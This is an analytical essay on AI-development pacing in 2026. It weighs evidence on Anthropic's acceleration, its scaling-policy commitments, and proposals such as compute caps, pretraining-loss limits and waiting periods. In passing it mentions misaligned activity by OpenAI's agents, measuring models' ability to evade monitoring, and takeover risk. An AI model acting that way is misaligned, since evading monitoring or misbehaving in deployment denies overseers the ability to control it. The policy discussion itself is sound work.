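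None of it was a complete stop, either. A freeze on changes doesn't by itself halt a training run that uses existing environments, and most of the reinforcement learning paused in August had resumed by the end of the month. Anthropic calls this pacing within a company, which it defines as putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. It had paced itself by that definition, but that doesn't show how much it slowed down as a result.

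### How fast Anthropic is moving

Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its research for 11 weeks from mid-August to late October. METR's researchers saw internal performance data, staffing and compute figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

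The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyzes the tests, and a figure of 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. Tests with clear answers may also exaggerate progress on messier work. At the low end of the range, Anthropic barely sped up, but no part of the range shows a slowdown, and the estimate already includes any delay from the year's pauses.

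METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speedup to help from AI. Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic had Claude investigate how staff carried out each task and a separate Claude model grade the result, so the estimate is rough.

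Tadepalli thinks AI's direct contribution is smaller, under half. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a company has good reason to buy more compute for experiments. Some of the speedup then comes from that compute. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute didn't explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments is separate.

Tadepalli's explanation is the less favorable one for premise 4. AI help that spreads through a company may speed it up without anyone deciding to go faster, but a company chooses to buy chips for more capability experiments, and it could have used some of those chips for safety research.

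A company can speed up and still spend part of its lead on safety. Anthropic would have done this if AI assistance could have tripled its pace but the company only doubled it because it put more of the new capacity into safety. The July compute figure makes this unlikely, since only 6 percent of research compute went to safety when Claude was already doing much of the research. The data end about six weeks after Amodei's September essay, which is too soon to show whether his call to slow down had changed anything at Anthropic.

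Anthropic mostly agreed. In a statement quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much." He also acknowledged that Anthropic had made METR's work harder to check by removing evidence from the public version.

The *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other AI developers go faster. McCandlish gave the same reason and added that some of the material was commercially sensitive.

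Someone worried about the ratchet should welcome this secrecy, because it keeps followers from learning how the leader speeds up. But outsiders need the same facts to judge whether the leader is using its lead for safety work. It helps that METR's researchers saw more than they could publish, and their agreement with Anthropic let them disclose when a redaction affected their conclusions. They also reported that Anthropic's public risk report from August had, on the whole, understated how much the company was accelerating.

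### Rules that depend on rivals

If a company will spend its lead only under certain conditions, it would naturally state them in its safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company will do as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to stop if it couldn't make its models safe enough. Anthropic removed that commitment in Version 3, which it adopted early in 2026.

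The new policy gives the reply itself as the reason. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, it argues, the result could be "a world that is less safe." Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, works through what Anthropic promises instead:

- When Anthropic is in the lead, it commits to having a strong argument that its models are safe.
- When competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic commits to at least matching them. If a competitor goes further, Anthropic will try to keep up but doesn't promise to.
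- When a competitor is close behind and has weaker safety measures, the policy makes no specific promise. Mowshowitz considers this the most likely case and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead.

The first of these is premise 4 written as a rule, since Anthropic accepts the strictest standard when a delay would hurt it least. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is in the lead and whether its argument is strong. The leading American companies' models scored almost the same on public tests in May, and each company may have stronger models that outsiders can't test. Outsiders could therefore seldom tell when the rule applied.

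Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints directors, must also approve the risk report if the company goes ahead largely because its model adds little to the risk that other developers already create. This check matters because several companies could use the same argument at once, like Glover's bandits.

Anthropic's competitors have similar clauses. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework states that some precautions are much less useful unless the whole industry takes them, and that whether the company adopts them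 may depend on what others do.

OpenAI's clause is the hardest of these to abuse, at least as written, because of its conditions. But a developer with very low standards could give all three companies grounds to lower theirs, and xAI, another frontier developer, got an F for safety in July.

Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the July version of Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress." Anthropic crosses it when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock market launch, the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

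METR reached a similar view about an earlier date. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Crossing such a threshold doesn't necessarily slow development. In Mowshowitz's account of version 3, the planned responses to automated research are ambitious security projects, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, systematic alignment checks, better internal attack testing and published risk reports. Several of these would make an accident less likely, but he objects that they don't address the main danger of automated research, that capability could rise too fast for anyone to keep up. The planned responses don't include slowing down,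 which would address that danger directly.

### What the leaders say they have given up

In an October exchange, Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws, listed nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. Amodei then gave details to support his claim that the company has given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces both sides.

Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of compute, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and the weaker promises in version 3 of the scaling policy. He also cited a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place," which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that a company can still set an example when it isn't the leader.

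Amodei replied by listing choices from the past year that he said had required large sacrifices from Anthropic. The company supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety, when regulation was unpopular. It runs strict bioweapons filters that also block some legitimate users, and it delayed Mythos. It refuses to sell to companies based in China, clashed with the US Department of War, and gave 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei called Calvin's points about chips and compute ordinary business and defended the new scaling policy as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled some of the other matters better.

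Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic gave up a lot by making these choices, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. The choices are good evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety or principle. But in almost every case, it lost customers, influence in Washington or shares. Only the Mythos delay concerned the timing of a model's release, and Anthropic kept building stronger models during that delay.

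Amodei's idea of a race to the top helps explain why a company trying to act responsibly might give up revenue rather than delay. In this view, a lead is valuable mostly for the influence it brings, and a company loses less of that influence by giving up revenue than by delaying and falling behind.

So the company that most often uses its position as an argument has a reason to keep its lead. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related criticism in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he argues that Anthropic is racing toward both superintelligence and better safety practices, and that its competitors follow it in both. If even the best safety practices so far are badly inadequate, as he believes, then the improvement in safety doesn't make up for the race to superintelligence.

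Some of the company's staff have been harsher. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he criticized Anthropic and OpenAI much as Leike had criticized OpenAI two years earlier.

People who resign are not a fair sample of employees, because colleagues who are satisfied with a company's safety work have less reason to say so publicly. But Coxon and Leike could see how their companies settled conflicts between safety and speed, which outsiders mostly can't. Employees of the two companies also provided most of the signatures on the July statement about tools for pacing. This suggests that many employees doubt their company will slow down enough on its own, though signing doesn't imply criticism of an employer.

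### How far the premise holds

On this evidence, premise 4 is partly true. Anthropic gives up revenue, delays releases, and interrupts training when it finds something wrong. It has also paid for safety research on a scale its smaller competitors couldn't match. But its record includes no planned delay of several months to its next, more capable model while it was ahead.

If the April freeze and the August pause had each stopped all capability work, they and the three discarded days of training would have used about two months of Anthropic's lead in 2026. The actual figure was lower, because most work continued. Even two months would be at the bottom of the range in Greenblatt's Plan C, where a company relies on its own lead.

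In the earlier example where two more years of preparation halve the risk of a disaster, two months would cut it by about 6 percent, and six months would cut it by 16 percent. Both reductions matter when the risk is large. But someone who wants a careful company to stay ahead has to weigh this benefit against the downsides of getting ahead, including what followers gain from the leader's progress. If the leader races for years and then spends only a few weeks on safety work, it could easily have done more harm than good.

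Supporters of the reply can answer that this test is unfair because Anthropic has rarely had a clear lead to use, and a company that delays when its rivals are level falls behind. This is a good defense of the company, but it creates a problem for the reply. If competition keeps a careful company from building a lead, staying in the race doesn't give it more time for safety work.

Anthropic might instead use a clear lead for safety work if it had one. Its scaling policy commits it to a higher standard in that case, and the models it uses internally may already give it such a lead. OpenAI's experience is discouraging, since it had roughly a year's lead in 2023 and reportedly failed to give its alignment team the compute it had promised. Anthropic has stronger commitments and has given up more for them, so it may do better. But its policy is not enough to rely on, because the company can rewrite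 it and only the company can check whether its conditions are met.

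## Ways to slow that keep the lead

The argument is strongest against one company stopping while its American competitors continue, because at least one competitor is probably already level with it. Most plans proposed in autumn 2026 avoid that situation. Some would have American companies slow only as far as their advantage in chips allows. Others would bind all the companies at once, or have one company slow only if the others do.

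### Slowing within a compute advantage

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought in October, assumes that pacing would be good for safety and asks whether the United States can do so without losing its lead. The answer depends on whether one counts the lead in research or in chips. Even a short slowdown could erase American companies' research lead of a few months, but a company that slows down keeps its chips.

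Parrack's step from 3.5 times the compute to research 1.9 times as fast allows for the limits of parallel work. A leading American company can run more experiments at once than its Chinese counterpart and put more copies of its AI to work, but some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Speed therefore rises with only about the square root of compute:

3.5^0.51 ≈ 1.9

The American company could use this edge in two ways. It could do research with as much compute as the Chinese company has, which takes 29 percent of its own, and use the other 71 percent for safety, security and customers. Or it could do research with twice as much compute as the Chinese company has. That takes 57 percent and makes its research about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese company's, so its lead could grow even with 43 percent going to other uses.

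The first option doesn't depend on the figure of 1.9. With equal compute and equally good models and researchers, the two companies should move at the same speed, however hard it is to do research in parallel. Only the benefit of extra compute is uncertain.

This argument attacks premise 2, because in Gan's model a follower overtakes only a leader that is slower than the follower's own research.

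Parrack also thinks a developer that paces itself may lose little speed. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misaligned activity by its agents. A slower developer might have avoided some of these setbacks. That is plausible, but nobody knows how much slower OpenAI would have had to go to avoid them.

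Parrack raises three important objections. One is that China might pool its compute while the US could not. The US has nine times as much compute as China, but no single American company has all of it. If the Chinese government put every chip in the country into one project, an American company with a fifth of American compute would have only 1.8 times as much as that project, and its research would be about 1.35 times as fast. A company with less than a ninth would be behind. But pooling would take chips away from China's use of AI in factories, robots and drones. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Alexander argues that China is most likely to win in applications like these.

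Export controls might also fail. Alexander cites Institute for Progress projections that the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if there were no smuggling, and ten times as much with smuggling at the usual rate. If Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China directly, the US would add only about twice as much. By the square-root rule, American developers working at half speed need at least four times China's compute to match its pace. With nine times the compute they would be 1.5 times as fast as China, and with twice the compute only 0.7 times as fast. Whether the US can slow down this way and keep its lead therefore depends heavily on its export policy, which AI companies don't control.

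Finally, the US might misjudge its lead, since either side's best models may be secret. A rule based on research spending handles such a mistake better than one based on months of lead. Suppose American companies use twice as much compute for research as they think their Chinese rivals do. If those rivals secretly have twice as many chips as the Americans think, both sides advance at the same speed, and China doesn't gain ground through its own work. Counting chips would still not reveal a Chinese discovery that made each chip more useful.

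### What ordinary safety rules cost

Alexander also estimated the cost of rules much milder than a slowdown. The main American bills of 2025 would have required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so. He guessed that the testing would cost about $25 million for a model that might cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. People at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He allowed another 1 percent for outside audits and checks on where chips are, which he expected to be the next demands.

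If American companies have ten times China's compute and give up 2 percent of it, they could still train models 9.8 times as large as China's. By the square-root rule, that loss slows research by 1 percent, or less than four days a year.

Alexander probably overestimated the cost of training. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with far less compute than outsiders had assumed. A fixed testing bill is a larger share of a cheaper training run, but it is still tiny next to a leading company's other spending. For Anthropic, $25 million is 0.25% of one quarter's compute bill.

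The estimate is a good answer to people who cite China as a reason to oppose transparency laws. It is little help in judging a large slowdown, as Alexander acknowledges. He wrote that stricter rules might one day slow American AI substantially, perhaps just as China solved its chip shortage, and that the threat from China would then be a relevant objection. The proposals of late 2026 are already much stricter than the ones his estimate covered.

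### Moving compute out of capability research

Competitors will not believe that a company is holding back unless they can see how it uses its chips. Larsen and Dean's November proposal for the AI Futures Project would have each company log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals, which an outside auditor would check. Any work that makes models more capable would count as capability work, even if it also helps safety.

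On their supporting site, Larsen and Dean suggest that each company publish a report every two weeks describing about 30 of the projects it had put outside the capability category, picked at random with probability proportional to their compute. Outsiders could then judge whether the company had labeled its projects honestly. Companies would first publish these reports as part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in their financial statements or another form that carries real liability for false figures.

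In the proposal's example, a company at first uses 66 percent of its compute for capability work and 19 percent for serving customers. It then cuts capability work to 20 percent and raises the share for customers to 51 percent. The shares for research that doesn't add capability and for classifiers that screen for misuse each grow from 4 percent to 11 percent.

The 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean analyze is stricter. By Greenblatt's formula, a cut from 66 percent to 15 percent would roughly halve the speed of research if the number of researchers stayed the same. At about that speed, a leading American company would no longer be faster than its Chinese counterpart, which would still need about three years to overtake it. Larsen and Dean expect the cap to cause a year of delay, which they think is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to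 set up a more durable system.

This costs the companies much less than a pause, because the chips they take out of research earn revenue from customers. In Gan's model, a company did the opposite, moving chips from serving customers to safety research and losing revenue.

Verification is the weak point. Larsen and Dean say their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat. A company could use someone else's chips or misclassify capability work, and staff could do this without telling their leaders. Larsen and Dean think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent with extra measures. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 percent might be using 21 percent, and its research would be about a sixth faster than its competitors believed. Over a year, it would gain about two extra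 months of progress at the capped speed.

A company can also reverse the shift quickly by moving its chips back to research. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, warn that this could cause a spike in progress. But it also helps answer the argument that slowing hands the frontier to less cautious developers, because a leader that still has its chips can respond when a rival gets close. The danger is that the leader could also speed up in response to a rival that isn't close.

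### A common limit on pretraining

A cap on compute does not stop a company from advancing by learning to do more with the same chips, as a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out. Mowshowitz collects reactions to an alternative from OpenAI, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which proposes limiting how good a model may become at predicting text.

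During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict each next token in a huge collection of text. Its *loss* is a measure of how badly it does:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

A loss of 0.90, about the level of OpenAI's GPT-4o, corresponds to a typical probability of 41 percent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, which corresponds to about 50 percent. He doesn't know what those abilities will be, and he expects auditing models for misalignment to get harder at the same time. He therefore wants developers to commit to common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross a limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to today's monitoring of models through their written reasoning.

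Such limits would have to come soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A drop from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken eleven months at the old rate and takes less than seven weeks at the new one.

A common limit weakens premise 1 among the companies that accept it, because none of them can pull ahead in pretraining while another holds back. They give up the next generation of pretrained models but can keep selling and improving the current one. Pachocki made a further sacrifice by publishing OpenAI's own figures, which show competitors where the company stands.

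Loss per token is a poor way to compare companies' models because it depends on how each model splits text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good models have the same total loss of 90 on a passage. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. A limit set between those values would stop only the second model. Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily build a shared test set.

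Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on December 4 with Anthropic's loss data and three objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes the idea of shared measures but thinks a limit on loss alone would not work well. His first objection is that loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Faisal gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

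| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern. Their losses are almost identical, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. A developer can change its training so that the loss figure gets worse but the model doesn't, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit"). Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would spot that trick easily but might miss subtler ones.

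The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to its recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a badly chosen limit could slow AI down a little and make it more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Kaplan's post, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

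That last possibility matters most for the reply. Larsen and two colleagues expect companies under a limit to accumulate unused methods. If a company outside the agreement stole those methods, it could use them immediately, so the leaders' research would speed up a competitor while they held back. Larsen and colleagues also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. They still support Pachocki's proposal, because a delay gives people time even if faster progress follows, and because companies that have accepted one limit can add others. They would prefer to restrict new training methods as well, and they want a trustworthy outside body to judge compliance. Pachocki didn't name one.

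Kaplan would combine loss with three other measures: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. The combination is harder to cheat than one number, but the companies would have to agree on how to measure all four.

The leading developers may not be legally allowed to agree to slow down. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to restrict their output together, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like such a restriction. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Kaplan describes Pachocki's limits as something companies could adopt individually. Separate public promises are probably easier to defend in court, but a company can abandon its promise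 whenever a competitor gets close. A law setting the limit would remove both problems.

### Slowing if the others do

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes a way to move from one company's promise to a common rule. The first step is to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. This lets others check whether a company is keeping its promises, much as supervisors working inside a bank do, and it doesn't slow anyone down. Without such checks, neither a common limit for companies in democracies nor an agreement with China would be worth much.

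In November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. According to Parekh's summary, it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a model or using it internally. Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain thresholds until safety and security had caught up.

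The most specific proposal would limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait.

Waiting 14 days to use a new model delays progress by less than 14 days, because research continues with the previous model. If the new model makes research 25 percent faster, a company that waits 14 days ends up about three days behind where it would have been, and one that waits 90 days ends up 18 days behind. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore slows development most when AI is speeding it up most, which suits its purpose. The immediate disadvantage to Anthropic is very small.

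The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude almost worthless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations separate us from an AI that nobody can stop. On the generous assumption that all progress halts during each wait, the 14-day waits would add a total of 84 days, while the waits that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months.

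Häggström's main complaint is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He argues that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. His argument is part of a debate about whether AI companies should "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness," which Alexander has opposed and Mowshowitz has defended. But a delay at Anthropic delays the first dangerous AI only if no competitor would have built it at about the same time. With several American companies nearly level, the direct benefit could be close to zero, so the case for stopping rests mainly on raising awareness among those who hear about it.

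Anthropic has gone beyond its 14-day wait by delaying its next model six weeks and moving more than 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Parekh says Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January at the earliest, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's earlier record lacked a planned delay to capability work, so this one is the best evidence yet for premise 4. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is shorter than the two to nine months in Greenblatt's Plan C.

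Conditional promises fail if everybody waits for somebody else. Legislation would end the waiting among American companies, but Congress hasn't passed any. AI Futures Project has suggested starting with domestic regulation instead of an international agreement, and says that the US government could already require pacing with little preparation. A reader replied under the post that no existing law allows this, so the government may be technically able to require pacing but lack the authority.

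### What governments have agreed

President Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. Its commitments are voluntary. Amodei says the accord supports industry-wide steps similar to his embedded evaluators. On December 3, Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

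None of these measures limits how fast a company may develop AI. They could make a later limit easier to enforce, because auditors would already be in place. They also cover SpaceX, whose AI developer, xAI, had one of the worst safety grades in July. If a slowdown at Anthropic or OpenAI let xAI take the lead, outsiders would at least be checking its controls.

The US and China have agreed on less, mainly the dialogue on AI and the channel for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account said AI should stay "always under human control." Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written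 statement from the talks included this.

The two governments have therefore announced no speed limit, no common measure of capability and no inspections. Premise 1 still holds between the two countries. The incident channel could weaken the premise over time if reports of serious accidents persuaded both sides that racing was dangerous. Alexander suggests that visible American caution might also weaken it, by strengthening the officials and researchers in China who want more caution there.

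### Protecting the lead from theft

All of these plans assume that a leader can keep its advantage. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could take much of it overnight by stealing weights, copying research secrets or distilling models. Parrack adds that the leading laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile government and would probably need help.

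Delaying to improve security can therefore increase a company's average lead. Suppose a company has a six-month lead that a theft would wipe out, and a six-week delay to improve security would halve the chance of theft. The delay cuts the lead to 4.5 months. If the chance of theft was 20 percent, the average lead falls from 4.8 months to about 4, but if it was 60 percent, the average rises from 2.4 months to about 3.2. The delay doesn't change the average if the original chance was 40 percent. These figures are invented, and they understate the benefit because a theft also puts a dangerous model in less careful hands.

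Anthropic's security work includes separate, restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Parekh reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, and that its own models found many of them. If AI can do much of this work, security may take less time, though attackers will have AI too.

Some safety rules protect the lead as a side effect. Alexander notes that SB 53 requires companies to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Chips that report their location would help inspectors monitor an international pause and make smuggling easier to detect. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three bills on export controls and chip security, and answers worries about China partly by pointing to these other ways to slow China down.

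Secrecy can get in the way of verification, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence showed. But most of what inspectors need is different from what thieves want. A competitor that learns how much compute a company uses for research, or how low its loss has fallen, can tell how far behind it is but not how to catch up. Companies can publish these figures and still keep their methods secret, which is a reason to prefer such figures over detailed accounts of how a company trains its models.

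Security also has the drawback of any crackdown on copying, that followers who can't copy the leaders won't slow down when the leaders do.

### What is left of the reply

Each plan weakens the reply in a different place.

| Form of slowing | Premise it weakens most | What remains of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Using the compute advantage | 2 | American rivals have the chips to pass a company that does this alone |
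| Capping capability compute | 2 | A company can hide research or drop the cap when it feels threatened |
| Common limits on loss | 1 | Companies can go around the limit with reinforcement learning |
| Waiting periods | 1, if they become law | A voluntary wait long enough to matter puts a company behind |
| Better security | 2 | Followers continue their own research |

The reply is weakest when these measures work together across the whole American industry. A legal cap on capability compute would stop one American company from overtaking another, and export controls and security would limit what China could gain in the meantime. The reply then holds only if China, largely through its own work, would overtake companies that still had several times its compute. On the figures used in this debate, that would take years unless export controls failed, China pooled its compute nationally, or Chinese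 researchers made a major discovery.

Developers outside any agreement remain a problem. Amodei's framework covers only developers near the frontier, so a small American company might be exempt at first, but the rules would apply to it as it got close. Foreign developers and secret projects would never have to comply, and the compute a secret project needed to reach a given level of capability would fall every year as methods improved. A long slowdown needs regular checks on how close these developers are to the frontier and a rule, set in advance, for how the leaders would respond.

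Some outsiders can do damage without coming near the frontier. Anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3 already has a capable hacking model, and the leaders can't take it back by making promises to each other. Slowing the frontier would delay stronger open-weight models, to the extent that their developers depend on the leaders, and give the people who defend software more time to prepare.
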